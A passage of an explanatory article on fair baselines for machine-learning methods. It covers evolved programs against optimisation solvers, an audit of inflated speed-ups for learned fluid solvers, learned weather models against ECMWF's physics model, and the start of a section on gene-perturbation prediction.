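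The solvers did not prove that their larger packings are optimal. For six or more polygons, the limit they proved was generally no better than the one given by comparing areas. On these problems, they were therefore strong search methods, much like the evolved programs.

The solvers' success also depended on the formulation. Berthold and colleagues tried five versions of the polygon model on 750 instances. One version required the centres of two polygons to be a minimum distance apart, which is redundant because the ban on overlap already implies it. The solvers found a solution for 734 instances with this condition and 416 without it. Writing the polygon model takes some graduate-level optimisation, so the solver baseline also uses expert knowledge.

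Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, and the other three work for the institute that develops SCIP. They therefore had an interest in solvers doing well, but anyone can check whether a packing is valid.

Evolved programs often call conventional optimisers. ShinkaEvolve's best circle-packing program combined simulated annealing with SLSQP, a standard method for improving a solution step by step. Berthold and colleagues point out that OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, also ended up using SLSQP to pack 26 circles. On these problems, much of the language model's contribution is choosing and setting up a solver.

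### Where evolved programs still lead

Solvers struggle when the number of pairs of objects is large. A solver model for 32 circles has 496 non-overlap conditions, while one for AlphaEvolve's kissing arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions would have 6,523 coordinates and over 175,000 non-overlap conditions. Berthold and colleagues say their approach does not suit this problem. The sampling baselines were also far behind on it, so AlphaEvolve has a clear lead over both alternatives there.

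Language-model program search has also produced strong results in matrix multiplication. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. One new method multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), a system based on OpenEvolve improved results on how many ones a matrix can contain without a forbidden pattern.

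Loops have improved as well. *EvoX* (2026) describes a loop that changes its own search strategy during a run. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, it had the best result among the open evolutionary systems on all eight mathematical tasks. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven within 100 steps. Beating other loops does not establish that it would beat random sampling, since ShinkaEvolve had also beaten other systems.

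Georgiev and colleagues concede that traditional methods in expert hands could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements. They defend the system mainly on generality and cost. Setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours, and they expect a traditional approach without existing code would typically take much longer. For one autocorrelation inequality, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small language model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. The small model did not find the best constructions for a harder problem, Nikodym sets.

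AlphaEvolve can also search for a program that works for every problem size, whereas a solver returns a numerical solution for one size at a time. For one problem, it found a general construction, which two other AI systems then proved correct and turned into a computer-checked proof. A solver's list of coordinates would be a much less useful starting point for a proof. Georgiev and colleagues add that AlphaEvolve sometimes performs poorly when the score does not improve gradually as solutions get better.

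### Single prompts to stronger models

The models of late 2026 have made the search loop look less necessary. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch ("OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..."). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. This is close to sampling once per problem, and it produced results on roughly 9 per cent of them.

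The model may now do part of the search itself, since it can try and discard many ideas before it answers. On the nine mathematical problems, Gideoni and colleagues limited the models to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per request, so those results are weak evidence about models that reason at length. Larger budgets may not give elaborate loops an advantage either. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs, on a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

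A loop may also add more on packing problems than on proofs, because a program that searches for a packing returns a score that the next attempt can use, while a failed proof may give much less guidance. The fairest test of a loop today would give the same model the same budget with and without the loop, on problems that a single prompt did not solve.

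## Machine-learning solvers for fluid equations and the speed-ups they report

In the earlier cases, researchers mostly compared methods by the quality of their solutions, but they judge neural networks that simulate fluids mainly on speed. These networks are usually less accurate than the classical solver that produced their training data, but they run faster, and papers report how much faster as a speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how accurate the classical solver has to be in the comparison.

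### How a solver trades accuracy for time

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity changes across space and time. The Navier–Stokes equations, for example, describe the velocity and pressure of a fluid. Few flows have a known exact solution, so a numerical solver approximates them. It divides space into a grid, stores values for each cell, and uses the neighbouring cells to calculate every value a short time later. It repeats this step until it reaches the end time.

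A finer grid gives a smaller error but takes longer to compute. In a second-order method, the error shrinks with the square of the cell width, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter. In two dimensions, this takes four times as many cells. It usually also takes twice as many time steps, because a stability limit called the CFL condition requires steps short enough that the flow crosses no more than about one cell in each. The work therefore grows with the cube of the resolution (the number of cells along one side), so doubling the resolution takes eight times the work.

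A neural surrogate is a network trained on a solver's output to predict the result directly. In a test from *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026), one pass through a network advances a two-dimensional flow by one unit of time, while the classical solver needs 64 to 512 steps, depending on the grid. Other systems keep the solver and train only part of it, such as the pressure calculation.

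Suppose a fine-grid solver takes 100 seconds with an error of 0.1 per cent, while a network takes 1 second with an error of 1 per cent. The network is 100 times faster than that solver, but only about three times faster than a solver with the same 1 per cent error, which can use a coarser grid. With a second-order method, allowing ten times the error lets the cells be √10, or about 3.2, times as wide. This cuts the solver's running time by a factor of 3.2 cubed, or about 32, to about 3 seconds.

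The same reasoning gives different run times for other solvers. In three dimensions, run time grows with the fourth power of the resolution, so the coarser grid would take 1 second and the speed-up would disappear. A fourth-order method in two dimensions could widen its cells only 1.8 times, so it would take 18 seconds. These estimates assume that the error keeps following the same rule on coarse grids, which is not true of every flow.

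### An audit of 76 claims

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how often published speed-ups come from unfair comparisons. In a search that ended on 1 April 2023, they went through the publications of 258 researchers and the articles that cite two key papers, and shortlisted 358 articles. Of these, 82 used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed, or a stand-in for speed such as grid size, with that of a standard solver. They excluded learned weather models and physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which train a network to satisfy the equation and are much slower than standard solvers.

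Of the 82 articles, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver, 4 reported doing worse and 2 had mixed results. McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 against two rules:

- **Equal accuracy or equal run time.** Researchers must coarsen the standard solver, or cut its iterations, until it matches the network's accuracy or its run time.
- **An efficient solver.** The standard solver must be a good one for that particular equation, since a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower.

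Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79 per cent, broke at least one rule. More than 40 broke the equal-accuracy rule and 25 broke the efficient-solver rule. Of the other 16 articles, 14 made a fair comparison and two were doubtful. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller speed-ups, such as twofold or fourfold, while the unfair ones included claims of 100,000-fold and a million-fold.

Deciding whether a solver is efficient takes judgement, and McGreivy and Hakim rated an article as passing when they were unsure. They emailed the researchers behind every article and received 15 replies about 23 articles. Seven agreed with the ratings, six disagreed and two gave more information. The replies led to changes in seven table entries, too few to affect the overall findings.

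### Ten comparisons against stronger solvers

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with a better classical solver. In seven of them the classical solver beat the learned one. These are six of the ten:

| Learned solver | Equation | Published result | Against the stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator (FNO) | Navier–Stokes, 2D | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
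| DeepONet | Advection, 1D | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | Burgers, 1D | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Kochkov and colleagues | Navier–Stokes, 2D | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Bar-Sinai and colleagues | Burgers, 1D | 4 to 8 times fewer grid values | 2 to 4 times fewer |
| Tang and colleagues | Poisson, 2D | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

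Advection carries a shape along at a given speed. Burgers' equation is a simple model of a flow that can form shocks. Poisson's equation gives the pressure in many fluid simulations.

The FNO comparison did not follow the equal-accuracy rule. Its developers timed a solver on a 256 × 256 grid at 2.2 seconds and the network at 0.005 seconds, a 440-fold difference. McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy on a 7 × 7 grid, using a method that stores eight numbers per cell to describe how the flow varies inside it. The network was still seven times faster than this solver, but it ran on a GPU and the solver ran on a laptop CPU.

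Kochkov and colleagues put a network inside a coarse-grid solver and compared it with a classical solver at equal accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim recommend their plot of runtime against accuracy as a model. However, the classical solver was a weak baseline. It used a finite-volume method, and a pseudo-spectral method, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, ran more than 80 times faster on a GPU. Kochkov's team later found that a spectral solver was faster than a similar learned solver. This is strong evidence because the team had good reason to prefer the opposite result.

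The ten articles are not a random sample. Most are highly cited, and they cover one- and two-dimensional problems on simple shapes, where efficient classical methods work best. Learned solvers could do better on complicated three-dimensional flows.

### Missing negative results

Only 4 of the 82 articles reported a loss, and McGreivy and Hakim suspected that many failures are never published. They looked through the 400 articles that cited Kochkov and colleagues' paper and found 232 whose abstracts mention experimental results. Of these, 220 mention only positive results, 12 mention both kinds, and none mentions only negative ones.

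They also compared the 76 articles with 60 articles on PINNs. A PINN usually takes hours or days to solve accurately a problem that a standard solver finishes in seconds or minutes, so its developers must know that it is slower. The abstracts of 80 per cent of the 76 articles compare the method's speed or computing requirements with those of a standard solver, against 8 per cent for the PINN articles.

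The gap between 80 and 8 per cent is partly an artefact of selection, because the 76 articles had to report a speed comparison to be included and the PINN articles did not. The PINN figures still matter on their own. All 60 articles used a standard solver to measure accuracy, but 53 never compared its computing time with the network's. Some researchers may have thought the result too well known to mention. McGreivy and Hakim call these figures evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

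### Spreading the training cost over many runs

Researchers who defend surrogates reply that speed on a single run matters less than the total cost of many runs. An engineer who tests thousands of wing shapes, or a scientist who wants to know how uncertain a forecast is, solves nearly the same problem again and again. The network needs training only once, so its cost per run shrinks. The number of runs after which it pays off is

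N = (cost of training data + cost of training) / (solver time − network time)

where the solver has the same accuracy as the network. In the example above, suppose the network trained on 1,000 fine-grid solutions of 100 seconds each, and the training itself took another 20,000 seconds. Against the fine-grid solver, which takes 99 seconds longer than the network, the network pays off after about 1,200 runs. Against the coarsened solver it saves only 2.2 seconds a run, and it needs about 55,000 runs. A comparison at unequal accuracy therefore exaggerates this benefit as well.

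FNO's developers tested it on an inverse problem, which means working back from measurements to their cause. Their method tried 30,000 candidate initial states of a flow. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, point out that this took about 12 hours with the network, nearly all of it for generating data and training, and would have taken over 18 hours with the solver. The speed-up was therefore 440-fold per run but 1.5-fold for the whole job. Even that gain depends on comparing the network with a solver that takes 2.2 seconds per run. If McGreivy and Hakim's sevenfold speed-up also held here, a solver of matching accuracy would need about 18 minutes for all 30,000 runs.

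Classical methods for inverse problems use the equation to calculate how to adjust a guess, so they may need far fewer than 30,000 runs. Huang and colleagues note that the original PINN paper did not compare its inverse results with these methods.

Huang and colleagues measured the break-even point for Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through rock. They compared FNO on a GPU with an efficient solver on one processor core, at equal accuracy. With 1,000 training solutions on a 64 × 64 grid, the network broke even after 31,000 runs. On a 512 × 512 grid, it needed 920,000. The network's error depended mostly on the amount of training data, so a finer grid made it slower but hardly more accurate, and the solver could always match its accuracy on a coarse grid.

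Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, are more optimistic about networks on hard problems. They ran networks and solvers on the same kind of GPU and gave each network a fixed budget for data and training. On simple flows in a square with periodic boundaries, the networks typically needed hundreds of thousands of runs to make up for that budget. On BreakFlow, a new set of flows past several rectangular obstacles, most needed only a few thousand. Using a coarser grid does not help the solver much on BreakFlow, because the error rises sharply even when the time saved is only 10 per cent.

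How fine a grid the solver needs may explain these results. A coarse grid was enough for the seepage problem, regardless of the resolution of the network's output. Flow around obstacles needs a fine grid, so the solver is slow and a surrogate saves more time on each run. Zhang and colleagues also found that the networks made up for their up-front computation after fewer runs as the flow became more turbulent, although their errors grew. The study's figures leave out the computation used to pre-train the general-purpose models, and they depend on how good the one classical code used for these flows is.

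Huang and Stuart compared a network with well-chosen solvers on three problems. They left out all the computing needed for training, which is the most favourable case for a network. At low to moderate accuracy, the network was roughly ten times faster on the seepage problem when it used a GPU, and about ten times faster on a turbulent two-dimensional flow. These speed-ups are close to the sevenfold advantage that FNO kept in the audit. The network also had the advantage on the third problem, car aerodynamics, where it predicted the pressure on the car's surface without calculating the airflow around it. Its error was 12 to 13.5 per cent, and an industrial solver needed 31 minutes on 256 processor cores to reach 12 per cent.

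At high accuracy, the classical solvers outperformed the networks on all three problems. On the seepage problem, doubling the training data from 4,000 to 8,000 solutions cut the network's error only from 0.56 to 0.49 per cent, whereas a finer grid could reduce the classical solver's error.

When nobody knows the equations well enough to solve them, a surrogate is justified by its ability to learn from measurements, and there is no solver to compare it with. The right baselines are then other predictors, including a trivial one that assumes no change. Most surrogates in this field, however, learn from a solver's output, so their equations are already known. Huang and colleagues mention RealPDEBench, a new collection of tasks that include real measurements, but regard its evidence as preliminary until others replicate it.

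### Benchmarks and papers since the audit

Brandstetter (2024) commented on the audit in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, calling learned solvers promising and asking for stronger benchmark problems. One of the ten comparisons that reversed came from Brandstetter's own work.

The established benchmarks do not enforce either rule. According to Zhang and colleagues, PDEBench, PDEArena, APEBench and The Well mostly score a network's accuracy and leave out how much computation it needs. Huang and colleagues found that no major benchmark combines strong classical solvers with tests on unfamiliar conditions. Which network performs better can also depend on the benchmark. FNO beat U-Net, an image-processing network, on all 11 PDEBench tasks, but on only 43 per cent of CFDBench tasks and 20 per cent of APEBench tasks.

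The 2026 proposals are stricter. Zhang and colleagues require comparison with a solver of equal error and count the computation used for data generation and training. Huang and colleagues give their top grade only to studies that use a strong classical solver, do at least three training runs and report each type of computation separately. Both proposals are voluntary, but the audit's argument is spreading. *Generative AI in Turbulence*, a 2026 review, treats the problem as a standard example of exaggerated claims.

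Newer papers partly follow the rules. *DGNet* (2026) plots computation against error for a classical solver on several grids, as the equal-accuracy rule requires, and reports that its network matches the accuracy of the finest grid with a fraction of the computation. The plot includes only one classical method, so it cannot show whether a faster one exists. *FrFNO* (2026) counts the 282 seconds spent on data and training, and still reports a 47-fold speed-up across 1,000 runs. But it compares its network with the solver that generated the training data, the mistake that the equal-accuracy rule is meant to prevent.

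*NOWS* (2025) avoids the accuracy problem by using its network only for a starting guess, which a classical solver then improves until it is accurate enough. The paper also calculates how many runs it takes to make up for the training time. It measures its time savings against a conjugate gradient solver, but McGreivy and Hakim recommend multigrid, which works on several grids at once, for large problems of this type. The savings might be smaller compared with multigrid.

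Some recent papers openly report unfavourable results. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) timed its fastest networks against classical solvers on the same GPU for ten tasks. The solver was 2.8 to 36 times faster on six tasks and about as fast as the network on two. The network was 2.6 and 3.0 times faster on the other two, both of which needed a lot of computation to simulate, in line with Zhang and colleagues' findings. These are times per frame, and the solver and network were not equally accurate, so a coarser solver might be at least as fast as the network on those two tasks.

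*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a surrogate that did not meaningfully speed up a larger simulation, because the part it replaced took too little of the total run time. The paper found no published case in which replacing such a minor part made a whole simulation measurably faster. It also discusses a simulation of stars in which nuclear reactions take 59.5 per cent of the run time and a surrogate calculates them a little over three times faster. Since the rest of the program runs at its old speed, the whole simulation would be only about 1.7 times faster, though the original study did not measure this.

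## Weather forecasting against operational physics models

The standard way to forecast the weather is to solve fluid equations for the atmosphere on a grid. Learned weather models now beat the physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on most standard scores. Specialists have improved that model for decades, so it is a stronger baseline than the weak classical solvers used to test many learned fluid solvers.

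### From persistence to the operational forecast

The weakest baselines are two trivial predictors, persistence and climatology. Persistence assumes that the weather will not change, so in an example from *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), the ten-day forecast for Vancouver at 18:00 UTC on 29 June 2021 is the temperature there at the same time on 19 June. Climatology is the long-term average for a place and time of year, such as noon in Bamako on the 150th day of the year. *WeatherBench* (2020), the public benchmark that many early learned models used, argues that a useful forecast has to beat both persistence and a climatology calculated week by week.

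The strongest baseline is ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Each run starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and a physics model calculates the weather forward from it. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre makes the analysis by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a previous short-range forecast. HRES is a single IFS forecast on a grid of about 9 kilometres. The ensemble, ENS, is a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and its spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) uses HRES as its main baseline and reports that one 15-day run on the 9-kilometre grid takes about 52 minutes on 64 machines with 128 processor cores each.

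A physics model is not always a strong baseline. The table comes from *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (2020) and gives the anomaly correlation, which measures how well predicted departures from climatology match the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 1. The 500 hPa height describes the air flow at about 5.5 kilometres. The learned network is the version trained only on past weather.

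| Forecast | 500 hPa height, 3 days | 5 days | Temperature at 2 m, 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Weekly climatology | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| IFS on a very coarse grid (T42) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| IFS on a coarse grid (T63) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Learned network | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Operational IFS | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

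The learned network easily beat the trivial predictors and the coarsest IFS, but it lost to the operational IFS in every column. The coarsest IFS did worse than persistence on temperature, so beating it means little. *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks* (2020) explains that the coarse versions keep the formulas for clouds, radiation and turbulence that ECMWF tuned for its fine grid, so they should not be expected to do well on a coarse one.

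### GraphCast and GenCast

*GraphCast* (2022) introduced Google DeepMind's graph neural network, which was trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state. It forecasts ten days ahead by repeatedly taking its own last prediction as input. GraphCast had lower error than HRES, an operational physics model, on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, a height and a forecast time. Most of the targets on which HRES did better were in the stratosphere. Without the two highest levels, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7 per cent of the remaining 1,180 targets.

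GraphCast produces a single forecast, but its successor GenCast produces an ensemble, so it can be compared with ENS. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) tested a version of GenCast that Google DeepMind had adjusted to ECMWF's operational starting data. This version beat ENS on more than 96 per cent of targets over 2023.

Learned models produce a forecast in minutes on one GPU and are also more accurate than operational physics models. Their speed-up therefore doesn't come from comparing them with a more accurate baseline, as many reported speed-ups over fluid solvers did.

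### Why squared error rewards blurred forecasts

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit or miss a town, and the wind there will be 30 metres per second if it hits and 10 if it misses. A forecast of 20 has the lowest possible mean squared error, even though the wind will not be 20 in either case. That forecast is wrong by 10 every time, so its mean squared error is 100. A forecast of 30 is right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, so its mean squared error is 200.

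Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that networks trained on squared error learn to produce maps that are too smooth and lack small-scale features. The effect grows with the uncertainty of the forecast. HRES forecasts one physically possible course of events, so it is fully penalized for putting a storm slightly in the wrong place.

GraphCast's developers tested how much of its lead over HRES came from blurring. They smoothed each model's forecasts with the filter that minimized that model's error. The blurred GraphCast still beat the blurred HRES on 88.0 per cent of targets, so blurring explains very little of GraphCast's lower average error, though its maps are still blurred.

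Ensembles avoid the problem if they are trained and judged on a different score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members, and lower is better. In the storm example, an ensemble with half its members at 30 and half at 10 scores 10 − 5 = 5 whichever outcome occurs. An ensemble with every member at 20 scores 10, so the CRPS favors the ensemble that represents the uncertainty.

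### ECMWF's own learned system

ECMWF built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, its single forecast became operational on 25 February 2025 and its ensemble on 1 July 2025. The ensemble network is trained with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as its loss.

*AIFS-CRPS* (2024), an earlier test of the ensemble, resembles a substitution test in reverse, because a network replaces the physics model. Both systems ran 50 forecasts from the same IFS starting states, from February to September 2024, so this replacement was the main difference between them. The network did better on most surface variables. Its rain forecasts were better for about the first eight days and worse towards day 15, and it could be worse at altitudes of roughly 16 kilometres (100 hPa) and above.

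The operational results are similar. Haiden and Chevallier report that the learned system's medium-range errors, up to about two weeks ahead, are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the IFS, the physics model. For rain the gain is about 10 per cent, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, June 2026) reports a gain of 10 to 15 per cent for temperature near the ground. The IFS has improved on this variable by about 1 per cent a year, so the learned system's lead equals more than a decade of progress. In winter, the learned ensemble typically makes 10 to 20 per cent fewer large temperature errors.

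ECMWF released version 2 of AIFS, its learned forecasting system, in May 2026, adding ocean waves and snow cover. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that AIFS has about 10 per cent less error in wave height than ECMWF's physics-based wave model, measured against buoys and satellites. In December 2026, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

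The physics model still leads in some areas. The network predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better but makes the storms too weak. Its temperature forecasts are worse in mountainous terrain, and Lang and Magnusson found that its ensemble was worse at predicting wind near the ground when checked against weather stations. During Storm Hans in April 2025, when up to 446 millimetres of rain fell in 24 hours in the southern Alps, both ensembles predicted too little rain, and the learned one predicted less. A likely reason is the network's coarser grid, which has cells about 31 kilometres wide, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics model.

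ECMWF also deliberately accepted a slightly worse score in version 2 of the single forecast. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that this version smooths less than the previous one, which slightly increases its squared error, but they consider it the more useful forecast.

### Which estimate of the weather counts as true

No instrument measures the whole atmosphere, so researchers usually score forecasts against an analysis, which is an estimate of the atmosphere's state. One common choice is ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, made with one fixed version of the IFS. Another is the starting state of the HRES forecasts, made with whichever IFS version was operational at the time. Both are built partly from short IFS forecasts, so they probably share some of the IFS's errors.

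Scoring forecasts against analyses can favour the physics model. *AIFS* (2024) found the network worse than the IFS at 100 hPa in the northern hemisphere when scored against the analysis, but better on temperature there when scored against weather balloons. The operational AIFS ensemble scores worse than the IFS for the first days of the forecast against analyses, but not against stations and balloons.

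The choice of analysis used for scoring can also favour a learned model. *GenCast* (2023) compared forecasts of cyclone tracks by their value to someone who must decide whether to pay for protection. GenCast was clearly better one day ahead when each system was scored against its own analysis. When both were scored against the HRES starting states, its advantage shrank, though it was still generally better. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, note that in the tropics a smoother analysis can lower a model's squared error, so a centre that scores itself against its own smooth analysis benefits from doing so.

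The starting data can also be unequal. For midnight and noon, ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours later, while the HRES starting state uses observations from up to three hours later. A network that starts from ERA5 therefore has information that would not yet be available to a forecaster working in real time. ECMWF's operational comparison removes this advantage by starting both systems from IFS analyses.

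### What the networks owe to the physics model

The learned models replace the calculation that steps the weather forward in time, but they still depend on the physics model for most of their data. ECMWF trained version 2 of the AIFS ensemble on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then on operational IFS analyses, and used no raw observations. The operational IFS also supplies the starting state of every forecast. The learned models' training data are physics-based estimates of past weather, corrected by observations, which may be why they can forecast better than the physics model that helped produce those data.

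Changes to the physics model can therefore make the network's forecasts worse. In one case, described in ECMWF slides from February 2026, a new IFS version changed the soil moisture in the starting data, and the AIFS then forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. It had learned that wet soil leads to rain, although the main effect is that rain wets the soil. ECMWF corrected the soil data and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture.

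The next IFS upgrade, in May 2026, made the existing AIFS worse in tests, so ECMWF had to retrain it and release both systems on the same day. Only five months of data from the new version were available. When Chantry and colleagues scored each version against its own analysis, Arctic temperature errors were up to 30 per cent larger than before, even after retraining. The degradation was less evident when they scored the forecasts against observations.

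ECMWF is also testing a network that forecasts directly from observations. If it becomes competitive, learned forecasts would no longer need the physics model to estimate the current weather.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Rare events hardly affect a full-year average. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested them separately in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), which a journal published in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each calendar month and land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the networks' training period. In 2020, values fell outside these limits in 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind.

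Over the whole year, the learned models GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than the physics model HRES at most lead times. On record-breaking weather, HRES beat both of them and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018, and they conclude that the learned models cannot extrapolate well beyond the weather they trained on.

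Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was between different kinds of forecast. A network trained on squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, while HRES forecasts a single possible outcome. On records, HRES was above the average of the physics ensemble in more than 80 per cent of cases, so its error was much smaller. Since even a physics-based average does worse than HRES on records, a network's larger error alone is not evidence that it fails to extrapolate.

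Selecting events because they turned out extreme also favours models that exaggerate, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on cases selected by the forecasts instead of the observations. They also let each model shift its forecasts up or down before counting hits and false alarms. HRES still won, and blurring does not easily explain that result because the shift can compensate for forecasts that are too mild.

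Wessel and colleagues ran the comparison with ensembles, testing two learned systems, an operational version of GenCast and Google DeepMind's newer WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They also included the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction called EMOS, which adjusts the ensemble's average and spread with six fitted numbers for each grid cell and forecast time. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. Both improvements are relative to the raw IFS ensemble, for forecasts three days ahead.

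| Ensemble | Improvement in CRPS, all weather | Improvement in Brier score, heat records | Heat records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | – | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with EMOS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles did better than the physics ensemble on records as well as on average. But EMOS, a simple baseline with very few fitted parameters, achieved over four-fifths of GenCast's overall improvement and more than half of WeatherNext 2's. The raw IFS is therefore not the strongest baseline for temperature near the ground, although most comparisons use it. In Haiden's figures, Germany's weather service also beats the IFS on this variable for the first four days, mostly by continually adjusting its model's parameters. EMOS did worse than the networks on records, predicting too many. For every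 100 records its forecasts implied, 72 occurred, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 148 for the raw IFS.

The result also depends on the reference data. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the HRES starting states contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The figures in the table use the HRES starting states, to which developers had adjusted both learned systems. When scored against ERA5, the networks were much closer to the IFS and had a worse Brier score than it did for records three days ahead. The networks did better again when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither had trained directly. For station records, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS's Brier score by 10 per cent three days ahead and 19 per cent three and a half days ahead.

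Single forecasts may also do better than the record study suggests. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities, using the best possible statistical adjustment, and scores the results. GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. The score measures how much information a forecast contains, not how well it warns someone who uses the predicted temperature without adjustment.

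For record heat, the evidence now favours learned ensembles over the raw physics ensemble, though it covers one year and a version of the IFS that ECMWF has since improved. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold, wind, rain or cyclones. The physics model is still the safer choice for a single, uncorrected forecast of a record.

### Why the comparison is trustworthy

Both sides of the dispute over extremes used forecasts from the public WeatherBench 2 archive. Anyone who doubts a published score can download the same forecasts and compute their own, which was impossible in the macro-placement dispute because the chip designs were secret.

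The baseline, ECMWF's physics model (the IFS), also kept improving, because specialists maintain it for daily use. Its November 2024 upgrade brought the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single change since 2011. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues found that the IFS had slightly overtaken Pangu-Weather, and that the lead of learned models tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on recent data. They put that lead at about a third of a forecast day in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, similar to the IFS's lead over other centres' physics models.

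ECMWF, which runs the IFS physics model, did much of the evaluation. It ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other outside networks from its own analyses, scored them against the IFS and reported that the best of them outperformed it. ECMWF had spent decades developing the IFS, so it had little reason to exaggerate that result. Since 2025 it has also had its own learned system to promote, which makes its more recent scores less impartial. Its member states, which use the forecasts, provide a further check. In October 2025, their advisory committee agreed that the learned forecasts led on many variables, but it also recorded their larger errors in cyclone intensity and a small loss of skill over the previous 12 months.

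## Predicting the effect of gene changes against an additive rule

Many large networks built to predict how a cell responds to a genetic change have failed to beat predictors about as trivial as persistence in weather forecasting. Learned weather models beat persistence and climatology, the trivial predictors in that field, long before they beat the physics model. No comparable physics model exists for predicting a cell's response to a genetic change.

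A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from it. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers raise or lower the expression of one or two chosen genes in each cell, a change called a perturbation, and then sequence the RNA of many thousands of single cells. Averaging the cells that share a perturbation gives its profile, a list of up to about 19,000 expression values on a logarithmic scale. Cells without a perturbation give the control profile. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs, too many for laboratories to test them all. The model's task is to predict the unmeasured profiles.

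### Four simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared deep networks with four baselines:

| Baseline | Prediction | What it takes from the data |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The control profile | The control profile |
| Average | The mean profile of all training perturbations, whichever gene the question is about | One mean per measured gene |
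| Additive rule | The control profile plus the separate effects of genes A and B | The measured profiles of A alone and B alone |
| Linear model | The average plus a correction for the perturbed gene | A 10 × 10 table of fitted weights and a short summary of each gene |

Only the linear model has fitted weights, so it is a simple learned baseline. The average also comes from the training data, but it is a trivial predictor because it makes the same prediction every time. The additive rule has no fitted parameters, but it needs a measurement of the effect of changing each gene on its own, so it can't be used for genes that nobody has perturbed.

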